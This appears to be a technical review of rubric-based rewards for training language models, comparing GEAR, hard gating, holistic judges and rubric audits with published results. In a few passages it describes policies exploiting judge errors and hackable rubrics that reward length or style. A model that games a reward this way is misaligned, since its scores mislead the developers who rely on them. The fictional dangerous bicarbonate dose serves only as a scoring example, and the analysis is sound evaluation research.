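GEAR can rank the safe bicarbonate answer first if the safe dose is a strong prerequisite for the formula, the multiplication, the patient data and the remark about severity. The long answer then keeps a fifth of the 13 points for those items and loses 1 point for the missing warning, so it scores 1.6. The short, safe answer still scores 9.

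However, the result depends on the direction of the links. In the potassium example, the parent is a reasoning step and the child is the conclusion. A graph builder that followed this pattern might make the formula a prerequisite for the dose. The short answer would then keep only 1 of its 5 points for the safe dose, and the dangerous answer would win 12 to 5, a larger margin than under the plain sum.

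The pregnancy example in the instructions has a similar flaw. Read literally, it removes the penalty for an unsafe drug if the answer never mentions the pregnancy. But the danger depends on whether the patient is pregnant, so the condition should refer to the patient, not the answer.

GEAR also covers only some kinds of interaction. A failed parent can reduce a child's credit to zero but can't make it negative, so a confident tone can't count against a wrong answer. Lv and colleagues also exclude criteria that can substitute for one another, so GEAR doesn't correct double counting.

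### Results against the sum and hard gating

Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, changing only the rule that combines the scores. Qwen3-8B judged the answers during training and the larger Qwen3-32B judged the results. The table gives averages over three runs on health conversations, writing tasks and legal cases (PLawBench).

| Model | Training reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench |
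|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weighted sum | 54.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard gating | 53.0 | 72.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GEAR | 62.5 | 82.4 | 76.9 |

GEAR came first and hard gating last in all six comparisons. GEAR still led the sum by 5.4 to 6.3 points with the benchmarks' own judges and grading procedures, including GPT-4.1 for HealthBench. It also led by 5.9 points when models from outside the Qwen family built the graphs, judged the training answers and graded the results.

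The links have to connect the right criteria. When the researchers rewired the graph at random, keeping the number and kinds of links, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.8 on HealthBench, slightly below the plain sum. With the correct links but the same $\lambda$ for all of them, it scored 60.4. Giving each kind of link its own $\lambda$ added another 2.5 points.

Another control tested whether rewording the criteria would be enough. The researchers wrote each dependency into the child criterion, so that it required both the condition and the original content, and then used an ordinary sum. This raised the average score across both models and all three benchmarks from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A developer can therefore get more than half of GEAR's gain without changing the formula.

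Two human annotators examined 180 links, judged 91.7% valid, and found that 87.3% of the valid ones had the right type. This audit could not detect dependencies the graph builder had missed. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, annotators preferred the GEAR-trained model's answer in 72.9% of decided cases. They judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, which is weaker evidence than a physician's or lawyer's view of whether the advice was right.

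### How much deserved credit GEAR removes

Lv and colleagues also measured GEAR's effect on individual scores, using an automatic test on links where the child scored at least 0.5 but the parent scored less. Under the plain sum, the child's undeserved points averaged 9.2% of the rubric's positive weight. GEAR reduced this to 0.3%, and hard gating removed it.

But both methods removed much of the credit that looked legitimate. When a parent criterion and its child both scored at least 0.5, the child kept an average of only 27% of its score under GEAR and 19% under hard gating.

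Part of that loss may be justified, because the test checks only one link at a time. It counts a child's credit as legitimate if one parent holds, even if another parent or a grandparent fails. If a child has only one parent, and that parent scores at least 0.5 and has no parents of its own, the child keeps at least half its score whatever the kind of link. The average of 27% is below half, so discounts from several criteria must often accumulate.

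Some of the loss comes from treating the judge's scores as probabilities. Suppose three criteria form a chain of strong prerequisites, and the judge gives each a 0.7 to indicate that the answer probably meets all three. The adjusted scores are 0.70, 0.53 and 0.44, so the last criterion keeps only 63% of its score. The adjustment therefore lowers a cautious judge's scores more for dependent criteria than for those at the top of the graph.

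On 300 cases that people had labelled beforehand, GEAR reduced undeserved credit from 8.2% to 1.0%. Child criteria kept 65% of the credit they deserved, compared with 23% under hard gating, but still lost more than a third.

Training may therefore have improved simply because GEAR cuts credit for dependent criteria so heavily that weight shifts to the basic criteria at the top of the graph. A plain sum with lower fixed weights for the dependent criteria might produce some of the same gain. The random graph doesn't rule this out, because rewiring also changes which criteria lose credit. Lv and colleagues didn't test a version with lower fixed weights.

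Stronger suppression, which raised every $\lambda$ to the fourth power and so reduced 0.6 to 0.13 and 0.2 to nearly zero, left almost no undeserved credit. But Qwen2.5-7B's average score across the three benchmarks fell from 72.6 to 68.0, not far above the 66.4 it scored with the plain sum.

### Why strict gates can fail

An all-or-nothing rule needs every verdict to be right. Suppose an answer meets five criteria and the judge is right about each one 92% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that it passes all five is

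$$0.92^5 \approx 0.66$$

so about a third of faultless answers get nothing. The figure is realistic for a good judge, since GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

In a real example from Yu and colleagues, the judge graded 95.0% of individual criteria correctly but graded every criterion correctly for only 87.3% of answers, even though the rubrics averaged just over three criteria. If the errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 85%, so the errors clustered only slightly.

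A sum is less sensitive to such errors because, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out, independent errors partly cancel when a reward averages many criteria. With the same judge and one point per criterion, a faultless answer would average 4.6 out of 5 on the five-criterion rubric, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

Even so, the all-or-nothing rule produces fewer wrong rankings than counting the criteria. When that faultless answer is compared with one that misses a single criterion, the all-or-nothing rule ranks the faultless answer higher in 62% of cases, lower in 2% and equal in 36%. Counting the criteria ranks it higher in 70%, lower in 6% and equal in 24%. The all-or-nothing rule therefore ties more often, and a tie gives the model nothing to learn from.

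Ties become much more common when the model is weak. If it meets each of five criteria half the time, independently, only one answer in 32 meets them all. In a group of eight answers, there is a 78% chance that none does. All eight then get zero, and GRPO can't learn from the group. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes the sparsity of such rewards as a challenge for training.

Longer rubrics make this worse. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses tasks with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria and rewards the model for the fraction it meets, because this gives a denser signal than overall success or failure. If a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet every criterion in 35% of attempts with a 10-criterion rubric, but in only 1.5% with a 40-criterion one.

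A strict reward can still work for a strong model with a reliable judge. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using a judge trained on human verdicts. The model scored 58.1 with an all-or-nothing reward, compared with 53.6 when rewarded for the fraction of criteria met and 55.7 with a mixture of the two. Their full method improved the model by 6.7 points, so it had probably met all the criteria about half the time before training. Most groups of answers would then contain both successes and failures. The test also counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, which favours a model trained on the same rule.

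### Why grouping helped where hard gating hurt

In Lv and colleagues' experiments, hard gating did worse than the weighted sum, but in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, all-or-nothing groups did better. The two rules use the judge differently. Under hard gating, the judge scores each criterion separately, and the formula then cancels a criterion's credit if any of its parent criteria fails. HealthBench rubrics have about 11 of these dependency links each, so one wrong verdict can cancel the credit from several correct ones.

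With ProRubric and verbatim groups, each group gets only one verdict, so the formula doesn't multiply separate errors. A wrong verdict still makes an answer lose that group's points, but it doesn't affect the answer's points from other groups.

The studies also measured success differently. Grouping mainly improved appropriateness, whereas Lv and colleagues used the ordinary HealthBench score, which mostly measures coverage. On coverage, the verbatim groups gained only 1.7 points over the sum, while hard gating lost 1.1 to 2.1 points. The two findings therefore differ much less when compared on the same kind of measure.

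The training rubrics may explain some of the remaining difference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used lists of more than 30 criteria written by language models, whereas Lv and colleagues trained on the shorter HealthBench rubrics, which physicians wrote and which include penalties. Longer lists give a model more easy points to offset an essential failure, so grouping has more to correct. The models and judges also differed, and only a direct comparison on the same prompts could separate these causes.

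For the same reason, GEAR's results don't show whether it prevents the damage that rubric training did elsewhere. Lv and colleagues didn't measure appropriateness, and their main results leave out the untrained models. GEAR-trained models clearly score higher than models trained on the sum, but they could still give worse advice than they did before training.

### Training on one group of criteria at a time

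In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) base the reward on one group of criteria at a time instead of combining them all. They sort HealthBench's criteria into completeness, accuracy, instruction-following, context awareness and communication quality, and switch groups after each pass through the training data.

They trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, tested them on the other 1,000 and averaged five runs.

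| Model size | One combined reward | One group at a time |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The gains are consistent but small, from 0.011 to 0.026. Lan and colleagues attribute them to the spread of the rewards. Averaging rewards across groups of criteria narrows the differences between answers, and they prove that this must happen if the groups have equal variance and don't correlate perfectly. Among answers to the same prompt, they measured a variance of 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate groups. They argue that the smaller variance makes good answers harder to distinguish from mediocre ones.

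This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. If averaging only shrank all the differences by the same factor, this division would restore them. The important quantity is the share of the spread that reflects real differences between answers. Averaging can increase that share by reducing the judge's random errors, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* argues.

The order of the groups also affects the result. Lan and colleagues added a search that briefly trains a copy of the model on each group, tests the copies and uses the group whose copy did best for the next full pass. When these trials used 30% of the data, the 4B model scored 0.746, compared with an average of 0.712 for five random fixed orders, and training took about 30% longer. The search used every group exactly three times in 15 passes, so the gain came from the order, not from extra training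 on a favoured group.

Alternating between groups of criteria doesn't make credit for one criterion depend on another. Within each group, the reward is still a weighted sum, so an answer can offset an unsafe dose with other accuracy points. During a pass that rewards only completeness, the dose doesn't affect the reward, so a thorough answer that recommends all 780 mEq can get full marks.

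## Is one overall judgment better than a checklist?

One overall judgment often does as well as a weighted sum of separate scores, or better, but mostly when the judge has read a rubric first. It also handles interactions between criteria without anyone having to specify them. For example, a judge that sees a correct formula and a dangerous dose in the same answer can give the formula little credit. Separate verdicts on each criterion have worked better for long lists of specific facts, and with weaker judges.

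Researchers use "holistic" for three different procedures: rating an answer without a rubric, giving it one score against a whole rubric, and picking the better of two answers, with or without criteria. Evidence about one procedure doesn't carry over to the others. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, for instance, the same judges preferred the trained medical model when they had the rubric and the original model when they didn't.

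### Ratings with and without a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each kind of rating as the reward, and whole-rubric scoring gave the best results overall. Compared with training on rubric-free ratings, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test. The weighted sum also improved on the untrained model, but by a smaller amount. Gunjal and colleagues describe its fixed weights as easier to interpret but hard to tune and sometimes "brittle". Summing four general criteria, such as correctness and concision, that were the same for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

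The rubric therefore helped, but adding up the verdicts on its criteria was the less effective way to use it. HealthBench also adds up points, so if anything it should have favoured the model trained on summed scores. But GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the test results, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would have scored higher on the test too.

A second experiment shows the source of the gain from whole-rubric scoring. The models were trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

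| Training method | HealthBench score, % |
|---|---:|
| Imitating expert answers, without a reward | 20.4 |
| Rubric-free rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer, without a rubric | 31.7 |
| Whole-rubric score, AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Whole-rubric score, AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Whole-rubric score, physicians' rubric | 34.8 |

A reference answer without a rubric helped almost as much as a rubric without a reference answer (7.8 points compared with 8.1). A rubric based on a reference answer added about 4 more points. Much of the advantage over rubric-free ratings therefore comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a rubric or a reference answer.

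Rubrics helped the weakest judge most. When Qwen-7B gave the rewards on a set of medical prompts, the trained model scored 22.0% with rubric-free ratings and 26.7% with whole-rubric scores. With Qwen-14B as judge, the scores were 24.9% and 25.0%, and with GPT-4o-mini they were 25.3% and 27.9%.

### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

At the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared AI judges' scores with grades from human experts. They tested five methods:

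- **Single rubric** is whole-rubric scoring in one call.
- **List of items** checks each item in a separate call and counts how many the answer meets.
- **Criteria decomposition** has a language model split a general rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. An algorithm fits the weights to 85 synthetic examples.
- **Metaprompting** has a language model rewrite the rubric in more detail.
- **Prompt optimization** searches automatically for better instructions, again using synthetic examples.

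The graded work included 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, 48 answers to specialized biology questions, and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the grading scale. Each arrow goes from the error with the single rubric to the error with criteria decomposition (for the essays and harmful requests) or with the list of items (for the two biology tasks).

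| Judge | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 → 18.0 | 13.3 → 38.7 | 26.3 → 15.5 | 6.0 → 8.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 → 13.6 | 9.8 → 23.5 | 12.0 → 14.4 | 3.8 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 → 14.2 | 11.4 → 21.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 4.1 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 → 15.5 | 10.5 → 19.6 | 13.1 → 14.6 | 4.5 → 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 → 16.7 | 14.6 → 25.1 | 17.5 → 14.8 | 10.5 → 13.1 |

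The single rubric had the smaller error in 17 of the 20 comparisons, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. The three exceptions all involved the smaller judges grading the biology answers. Dev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once.

Adding detail could make grading much worse. On the harmful requests, metaprompting raised every judge's error to between 44% and 52%.

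RAND's headline result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the baselines were weaker judges that also used the single rubric. Those figures therefore show the benefit of a better judge, not of overall judgment.

The best method also seems to depend on how the experts graded. They gave each essay one overall grade, which favours an AI judge that does the same. The scale for harmful requests was based on whether three people thought the model had complied. That question has no natural parts, and splitting it multiplied the error by 1.7 to 2.9. The experts graded the biology questions with lists of 1 to 22 items, and this is the only task where separate verdicts did better in any comparison. Criteria decomposition also changed the wording and fitted weights to artificial data, so its poor results can't be attributed to addition alone.

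### Separate scores for coverage and accuracy

The strongest result for splitting a judgment comes from law. In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) tested the DeCE method on answers to real legal questions. For each question, an AI judge turns the reference answer into a list of requirements and checks how many of them the new answer covers. Separately, it assesses how much of the new answer is accurate and relevant. The scores correlated at 0.78 with experts' judgments, compared with 0.35 for a single overall rating and 0.12 for older measures based on matching words. Experts needed to revise only 12% of the criteria the model wrote.

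According to *Thomson* (2026), a later report by DeCE's developers, the comparison used four legal experts, each with at least ten years of experience. If the single-rating judge did not have the same reference answers as DeCE, some of DeCE's lead may come from those answers rather than from splitting the judgment. Reference answers alone made a large difference in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues.

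DeCE also differs from an ordinary checklist because its second score, for accuracy, falls if an answer contains irrelevant or wrong material. General-purpose models tended to score higher on coverage and specialized models on accuracy, a difference that one overall rating would have hidden.

### Comparing two answers

To rate an answer, a judge must decide what deserves a 6 rather than a 7. A comparison avoids this, because the judge only has to decide which answer is better.

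Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested whether a checklist helps with each task, using eight AI judges and six ways of generating checklists. The judge answered yes, no or "not applicable" to each item and then gave its own overall verdict, so no formula combined the answers. On 885 pairs of responses, using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges. The researchers also tried using a checklist only where a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. This made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when judges compared two responses, but in none when they gave ratings from 1 to 5.

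The human ratings were harder to match because the raters often disagreed with one another. Some checklist items also moved scores away from the human ones. But the researchers read a sample of these items and considered over 85% usable, and most of the usable ones overlapped with criteria that people had written. A checklist can therefore lower agreement with human ratings even when its items are reasonable, perhaps because the raters gave some of them little weight.

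Furuhashi and colleagues wrote their checklists before the judge saw the answers. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, instead write a new rubric for every pair. Their judge first lists the important differences between the two answers. It then writes weighted criteria that address those differences, following a general guideline about what to prioritize. For each criterion $k$ it gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). A formula outside the judge combines them:

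$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

This is still a weighted sum, but the weights apply to only one pair of answers. The judge can so favour a confident tone when both answers are correct and a hesitant one when both are wrong, which a fixed weight would not allow.

Suppose the judge compares the short, safe bicarbonate answer with the long, dangerous one, giving a weight of 6 to the dose, 3 to the reason for a partial dose and 1 to the working. If the short answer gets verdicts of 2, 2 and −2, its score is $(12 + 6 - 2)/10 = 1.6$, and it clearly wins. But a weighted average can still count the same strength several times. If the judge splits the working into three criteria (the formula, the multiplication and the patient's data) and weights all five criteria equally, the short answer's score is $(2 + 2 - 2 - 2 - 2)/5 = -0.4$, and the dangerous answer wins.

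Jia and colleagues tested variants of the method on four collections of answer pairs, always with Qwen3-235B as the judge. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Method | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese part | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scoring each answer separately | 86.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Comparing without first listing the differences | 88.9 | 80.6 | 91.8 | 88.5 |
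| Full method | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 |

When the judge wrote the criteria from the prompt alone, it scored 86.2% on RewardBench 2 and 75.5% on PPE. That is no better than scoring each answer separately, so the gain seems to come from fitting the criteria to the pair of answers. All of these variants use criteria, so the results don't show how well the same judge would compare answers without them.

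The method also worked as a training reward. A model averaged 68.4 across five tests after training with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with the version that scores answers separately and 71.3 with the full method. Most of the improvement came from JudgeMark-v2, a test of how well a model judges writing, where the three scores were 43.8, 49.4 and 54.4. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the score fell slightly, from 82.2 to 81.2.

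Comparing answers in pairs takes a lot of compute during training. Sixteen answers to a prompt make 120 pairs, so Jia and colleagues pick one answer at random and compare the other 15 with it. Even so, the judge ran on 128 GPUs and scoring took 45% of the training time. The shortcut also makes the rewards depend on which answer is picked. If that answer is much worse than the others, they may all score close to 2, and the model then learns little about which of them is best.

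### Formulas, experts and a compromise

Psychologists debated whether formulas or overall judgment worked better long before AI judges existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

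Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight, but a forecaster learns that this person has just broken a leg, the forecaster should ignore the formula. The broken leg works like a failed essential criterion because it overrides all the other evidence. But Meehl warned that experts tend to see such exceptions too often.

In *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), the education researcher Royce Sadler criticized grading by formula. Markers sometimes find that a whole piece of work is better or worse than its marks on the criteria suggest. They may also notice an important quality that isn't on the list. Sadler argued that adding criteria can't solve this, because no list covers everything that might matter and the criteria overlap.

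Meehl and Sadler relied on different evidence. Meehl could check a prediction against what happened later, such as whether a prisoner broke parole. A grade usually has no later outcome to check, so the main evidence that a total of checklist scores is wrong is that an experienced marker disagrees with it. Most studies of AI judges likewise compare the judge with experts' opinions, and if those opinions are overall impressions, the comparison favours overall judgment. A study of medical advice could follow patients and check the advice against what happened to them, as Meehl did with predictions.

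In the 1950s, Daniel Kahneman designed an interview for Israeli army recruits that combined a checklist with an overall judgment. Interviewers rated six traits separately and only then gave an overall rating. As Kahneman recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the sum of the six ratings predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the old interviews, which had aimed at an overall impression from the start. The final overall rating predicted performance as well as the sum did.

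Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony later recommended a similar procedure for business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Decision-makers choose the assessments in advance, make each one separately, and form an overall judgment only after finishing them all. The delay is meant to limit the halo effect.

*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi, 2025) tests an AI version of this procedure on search results. An AI judge grades a passage from 0 to 3 on four criteria, each in a separate call: how exactly it answers the query, how much of it concerns the query, whether it is on the right subject and whether it gives useful context. In a fifth call, the judge sees the passage and all four grades and gives an overall grade on the same scale. An alternative method adds the four grades and converts the total, so that 10 to 12 points become a 3 and 7 to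 9 become a 2.

The researchers used these grades to rank search systems and compared the rankings with those based on human grades. The overall judgment gave the best or nearly the best result in 14 of 36 comparisons, and the sum did so in 15. With the small model LLaMA-3-8B, the sum sometimes did much better. On a 2019 collection, one ranking based on the sum had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking, compared with 0.35 for the overall judgment. The sum had an advantage because Farzi had chosen its cut-offs to match human judgments. The overall judgment was often too high. Of its grades that differed from the human grade by at least two levels, 92% were too high.

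Adding up the scores and making a delayed overall judgment worked about equally well for these passages, as they had for Kahneman's recruits. But neither study selected cases where the criteria interact strongly. On the long bicarbonate answer, a final judge could see that the dose had failed its criterion and discount the credit for the working, while a sum would still include that credit.

*LexRAG* (2025), a benchmark of legal consultations, has the judge rate five qualities and then give an overall score in the same reply, which takes less compute than rating each quality separately. The overall score still comes last, but an early rating can influence the later ones.

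### What an overall judgment hides

Length and style can sway a judge that has no instructions about what to reward. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, training on rubric-free ratings raised a model's AlpacaEval win rate, but not its length-corrected win rate. Giving the judge a rubric doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, whole-rubric scores led to answers almost as long as those from the weighted sum. *LexRAG* reminds its judges that longer responses aren't always better.

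An overall judgment still gives each criterion a weight, but nobody can read the weights. If a judge gives the safe bicarbonate answer a 6 and the dangerous one a 4, the developer can't tell from the scores whether the dose or the length made the difference. A new version of the judge might weigh dose and length differently without the developer noticing. The judge can explain its score, but the explanation may not describe what determined it.

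An overall score is also harder to challenge. Suppose a developer objects that the long bicarbonate answer shouldn't get the 3 points for its step-by-step calculation. Under a weighted sum, correcting that verdict lowers the total from 12 to 9 and changes nothing else. With an overall score of 4 out of 10, the developer can only ask for a new rating, which may differ for unrelated reasons.

Separate scores are also more useful for finding a model's weaknesses. When DeCE's developers sorted its scores by jurisdiction and type of question, they found that all the models they tested had trouble with requests for a specific source and with multi-step legal reasoning. *Thomson* points out that such patterns, which a single score can't reveal, show developers where to add training data or human review.

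An overall rating can also lose fine distinctions. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and rated them from 1 to 10, so some had to tie. In GRPO, two answers with the same rating get the same reward, even if one is clearly better. The seven-item bicarbonate rubric allows whole-number scores from −1 to 22, but the extra precision helps only if the verdicts are reliable.

### Which method suits which task

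Whole-rubric scoring has worked better on tasks judged by overall impression, such as grading school essays, and on questions that don't divide naturally into parts, such as whether a model complied with a harmful request. Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default because it is also the cheapest method they tested. It also did better than the weighted sum as a training reward for medical advice, both in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

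Separate verdicts are more useful for answers that must contain many specific facts, especially if the judge is a small model. The RAND biology results and DeCE both support this. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test of Taiwanese law, also grades essay answers point by point, because a judge's scores are unstable when it gives one number for the whole question. Separate verdicts are also safer when someone will need to check or contest a score.

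For open-ended chat and writing, the best results so far come from comparing two answers using criteria written for that pair, though these results are mainly from one research group. But a comparison only ranks the answers and can't establish that the better one is good enough. If both answers to the bicarbonate question recommend 780 mEq, one can still be ranked higher.

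## How can a rubric be tested for interactions, and can its combining rule be learned?

A developer can test two criteria for an interaction by editing one answer into four versions and asking people to rate each version as a whole. A computer can also learn the combining rule from overall ratings of many answers. However, many learned rules only adjust the weights, and allowing for interactions barely improved the predictions in one direct comparison.

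### Four versions of one answer

For the bicarbonate question, a writer prepares four answers that differ only in whether they have a safe dose and a confident tone. One has both, one has only the safe dose, one has only the confident tone and one has neither. Raters who haven't seen the rubric score each answer from 0 to 10. The average ratings in the table are invented.

| | Confident tone | Hesitant tone |
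|---|---:|---:|
| Safe dose | 8 | 7 |
| Unsafe dose | 1 | 2 |

The interaction formula gives

$$I = 8 - 7 - 1 + 2 = 2$$

Confidence adds 1 point to the safe answer and takes 1 point from the unsafe one, a difference of 2. The best-fitting weighted sum gives tone a weight of zero and predicts 7.5 for both safe answers and 1.5 for both unsafe ones. If $a$ is 1 for a safe dose and $b$ is 1 for a confident tone, adding a term for the pair reproduces all four ratings:

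$$\text{rating} = 2 + 5a - b + 2ab$$

The edit test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also changed one feature of an answer at a time, but recorded how the reward changed. Here the ratings are the standard against which the developer can compare any reward.

The ratings can also set the strength of a link in a dependency graph. In GEAR, $\lambda$ is the share of a criterion's credit that remains when its prerequisite fails. If the safe dose is the prerequisite, $\lambda$ is the other criterion's effect on unsafe answers divided by its effect on safe ones. If showing the working raises a safe answer from 7 to 10 but leaves an unsafe one at 0, $\lambda = 0/3 = 0$. Confident tone raises a safe answer by 1 and lowers an unsafe one by 1, so $\lambda$ would have to be $-1/1 = -1$, which GEAR can't represent.

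Some interactions depend on the rating scale. Ratings of 9, 6, 6 and 4 give $I = 1$, but each criterion multiplies the rating by 1.5, so taking logarithms removes the interaction. A reversal like the one for confident tone is stronger evidence of an interaction, because it remains under any rescaling that keeps the ratings in the same order.

The versions can be hard to write. An answer can't easily show the multiplication in the bicarbonate formula without also applying the formula, so there may be no version that meets only the first criterion. Adding content also makes an answer longer, and raters may respond to the length.

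### How many ratings the test needs

The interaction $I$ is calculated from four averages, so the error in each average adds to its uncertainty. If individual ratings of a version have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each version gets $n$ independent ratings, the standard error of $I$ is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 1.5$ and nine ratings per version, the standard error is 1, so an estimate of 2 is barely distinguishable from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 2, you would need about 18 ratings per version, or 72 in total.

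If each person rates all four versions, differences in strictness between raters cancel, because two of each person's ratings enter the formula with a plus sign and two with a minus sign. But someone who sees all four versions may guess the purpose of the test and exaggerate the differences between them.

People can also disagree widely about overall quality. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rated work that others had produced with AI, such as images and outreach messages. Their ratings had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.30. An AI judge's scores also had a correlation of 0.30 with the average of the three people's ratings. Using an AI judge would make the four-version test much cheaper, but the test would measure the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

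A rubric with 11 criteria, about the average for HealthBench, has 55 pairs. Testing each pair separately would take 220 versions of the answer. Sharing versions between pairs reduces this to 67: one that meets every criterion, 11 that each miss one and 55 that each miss two. At 18 ratings per version, a single prompt would still need 1,206 ratings. Even if no criteria interacted, about three of the 55 tests would look significant at the usual 5% level.

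It is more practical to test only the pairs that someone already suspects of interacting, such as the safe dose with each of the other criteria. A model that proposes dependency links, as in GEAR, could also suggest pairs to test. Testing pairs can still miss interactions among three or more criteria.

### Auditing the rubric

A rubric can also be checked with less effort by examining it without any answers. Aich and colleagues built a list of common faults from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, three for each rubric. The experts first wrote open-ended criticisms. GPT-5.2 grouped these into possible categories, which the experts revised over four rounds into a final list of nine.

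| Fault | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Terms such as "clear" have no definition or example |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader must check a fact but has no answer, source or procedure |
| Non-atomic criterion | One item bundles several requirements, so partial credit is inconsistent |
| Missing criterion | No item covers something the prompt requires |
| Rigid criterion | An item demands more than the prompt does, such as one particular method |
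| Redundant criteria | Two or more items score the same behaviour |
| Hackability | An answer can reach the top score through length or other superficial features |
| Misaligned criterion | An item grades the wrong goal or relies on a false assumption |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Points for secondary items offset failing the core requirement |

The list covers redundancy and compensation but has no category for a missing prerequisite. Annotators must not label two criteria redundant merely because one depends on the other. The instructions give the example of a file that must be valid JSON, a common data format, and contain certain keys. These are separate requirements, but a rubric could pass this audit and still give points for the right keys in a file that no program can read. The audit could also count a deliberate interaction as a fault. For example, if a developer merges two criteria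 so that neither earns credit alone, the result looks like a non-atomic criterion.

To measure compensation, Aich and colleagues define failure score retention, the share of the score that an answer keeps after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. The core criteria are those that most members of their simulated expert panel consider essential. If $C$ is the set of core criteria, then

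$$\text{retention} = \max_{i \in C}\left(1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}\right)$$

This is a worst case because the maximum occurs at the core criterion with the smallest weight. In the bicarbonate rubric, the weights add up to 23, counting the penalty as positive. If the formula and the safe dose are the core criteria, the retention is $1 - 5/23 = 0.78$. If the 4-point explanation of the partial dose is also core, the retention rises to 0.83.

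The audit covered 60 expert-written rubrics, half from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Average retention was 0.95, so an answer could fail an essential requirement and lose only 5% of the score.

The experts still put most of the weight on core criteria, 83.5% on average, but a long rubric spreads that weight thinly. If a rubric has ten core criteria, at least one of them has no more than a tenth of the weight, so retention is at least 0.90 however the weights are set. Only a gate or another non-additive rule can lower it below 0.90.

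Retention is also a weak test of whether the weights are right. Aich and colleagues moved weight from the core criteria to the others in 35 rubrics. In the most extreme version, the core's average share of the weight fell from 72% to 8%, but retention rose only from 0.956 to 0.996. The core's share is a much more informative measure of whether the weights are right.

The retention formula also ignores gates. If a veto gives zero to any answer with an unsafe dose, that answer retains none of its score, but the formula still gives 0.78. A developer can avoid this error by applying the rubric's actual scoring rule to a set of verdicts in which only one core criterion fails.

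*From Structure to Validity* (2026) tests criteria on sample answers when it splits a broad criterion into narrower ones. It measures how much scores vary between answers, whether different AI judges agree, and how strongly the narrower criteria correlate, but none of these measures shows whether the criteria interact.

### Learning weights from preferences

Learning a combining rule requires examples with both criterion scores and an overall label, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. A program then searches for the formula that best predicts the labels from the scores. This estimates which criteria matter more from the labels, whereas Yang and colleagues asked a model.

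Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 AI judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 sources on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The judges considered each attribute separately and saw each pair in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. Even when two judges chose different overall winners, they agreed on which answer had more of an attribute in 85.9% of the comparisons analysed. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to come from how they weigh the attributes, although they agreed much less on a few important ones, including factual accuracy (64.2%).

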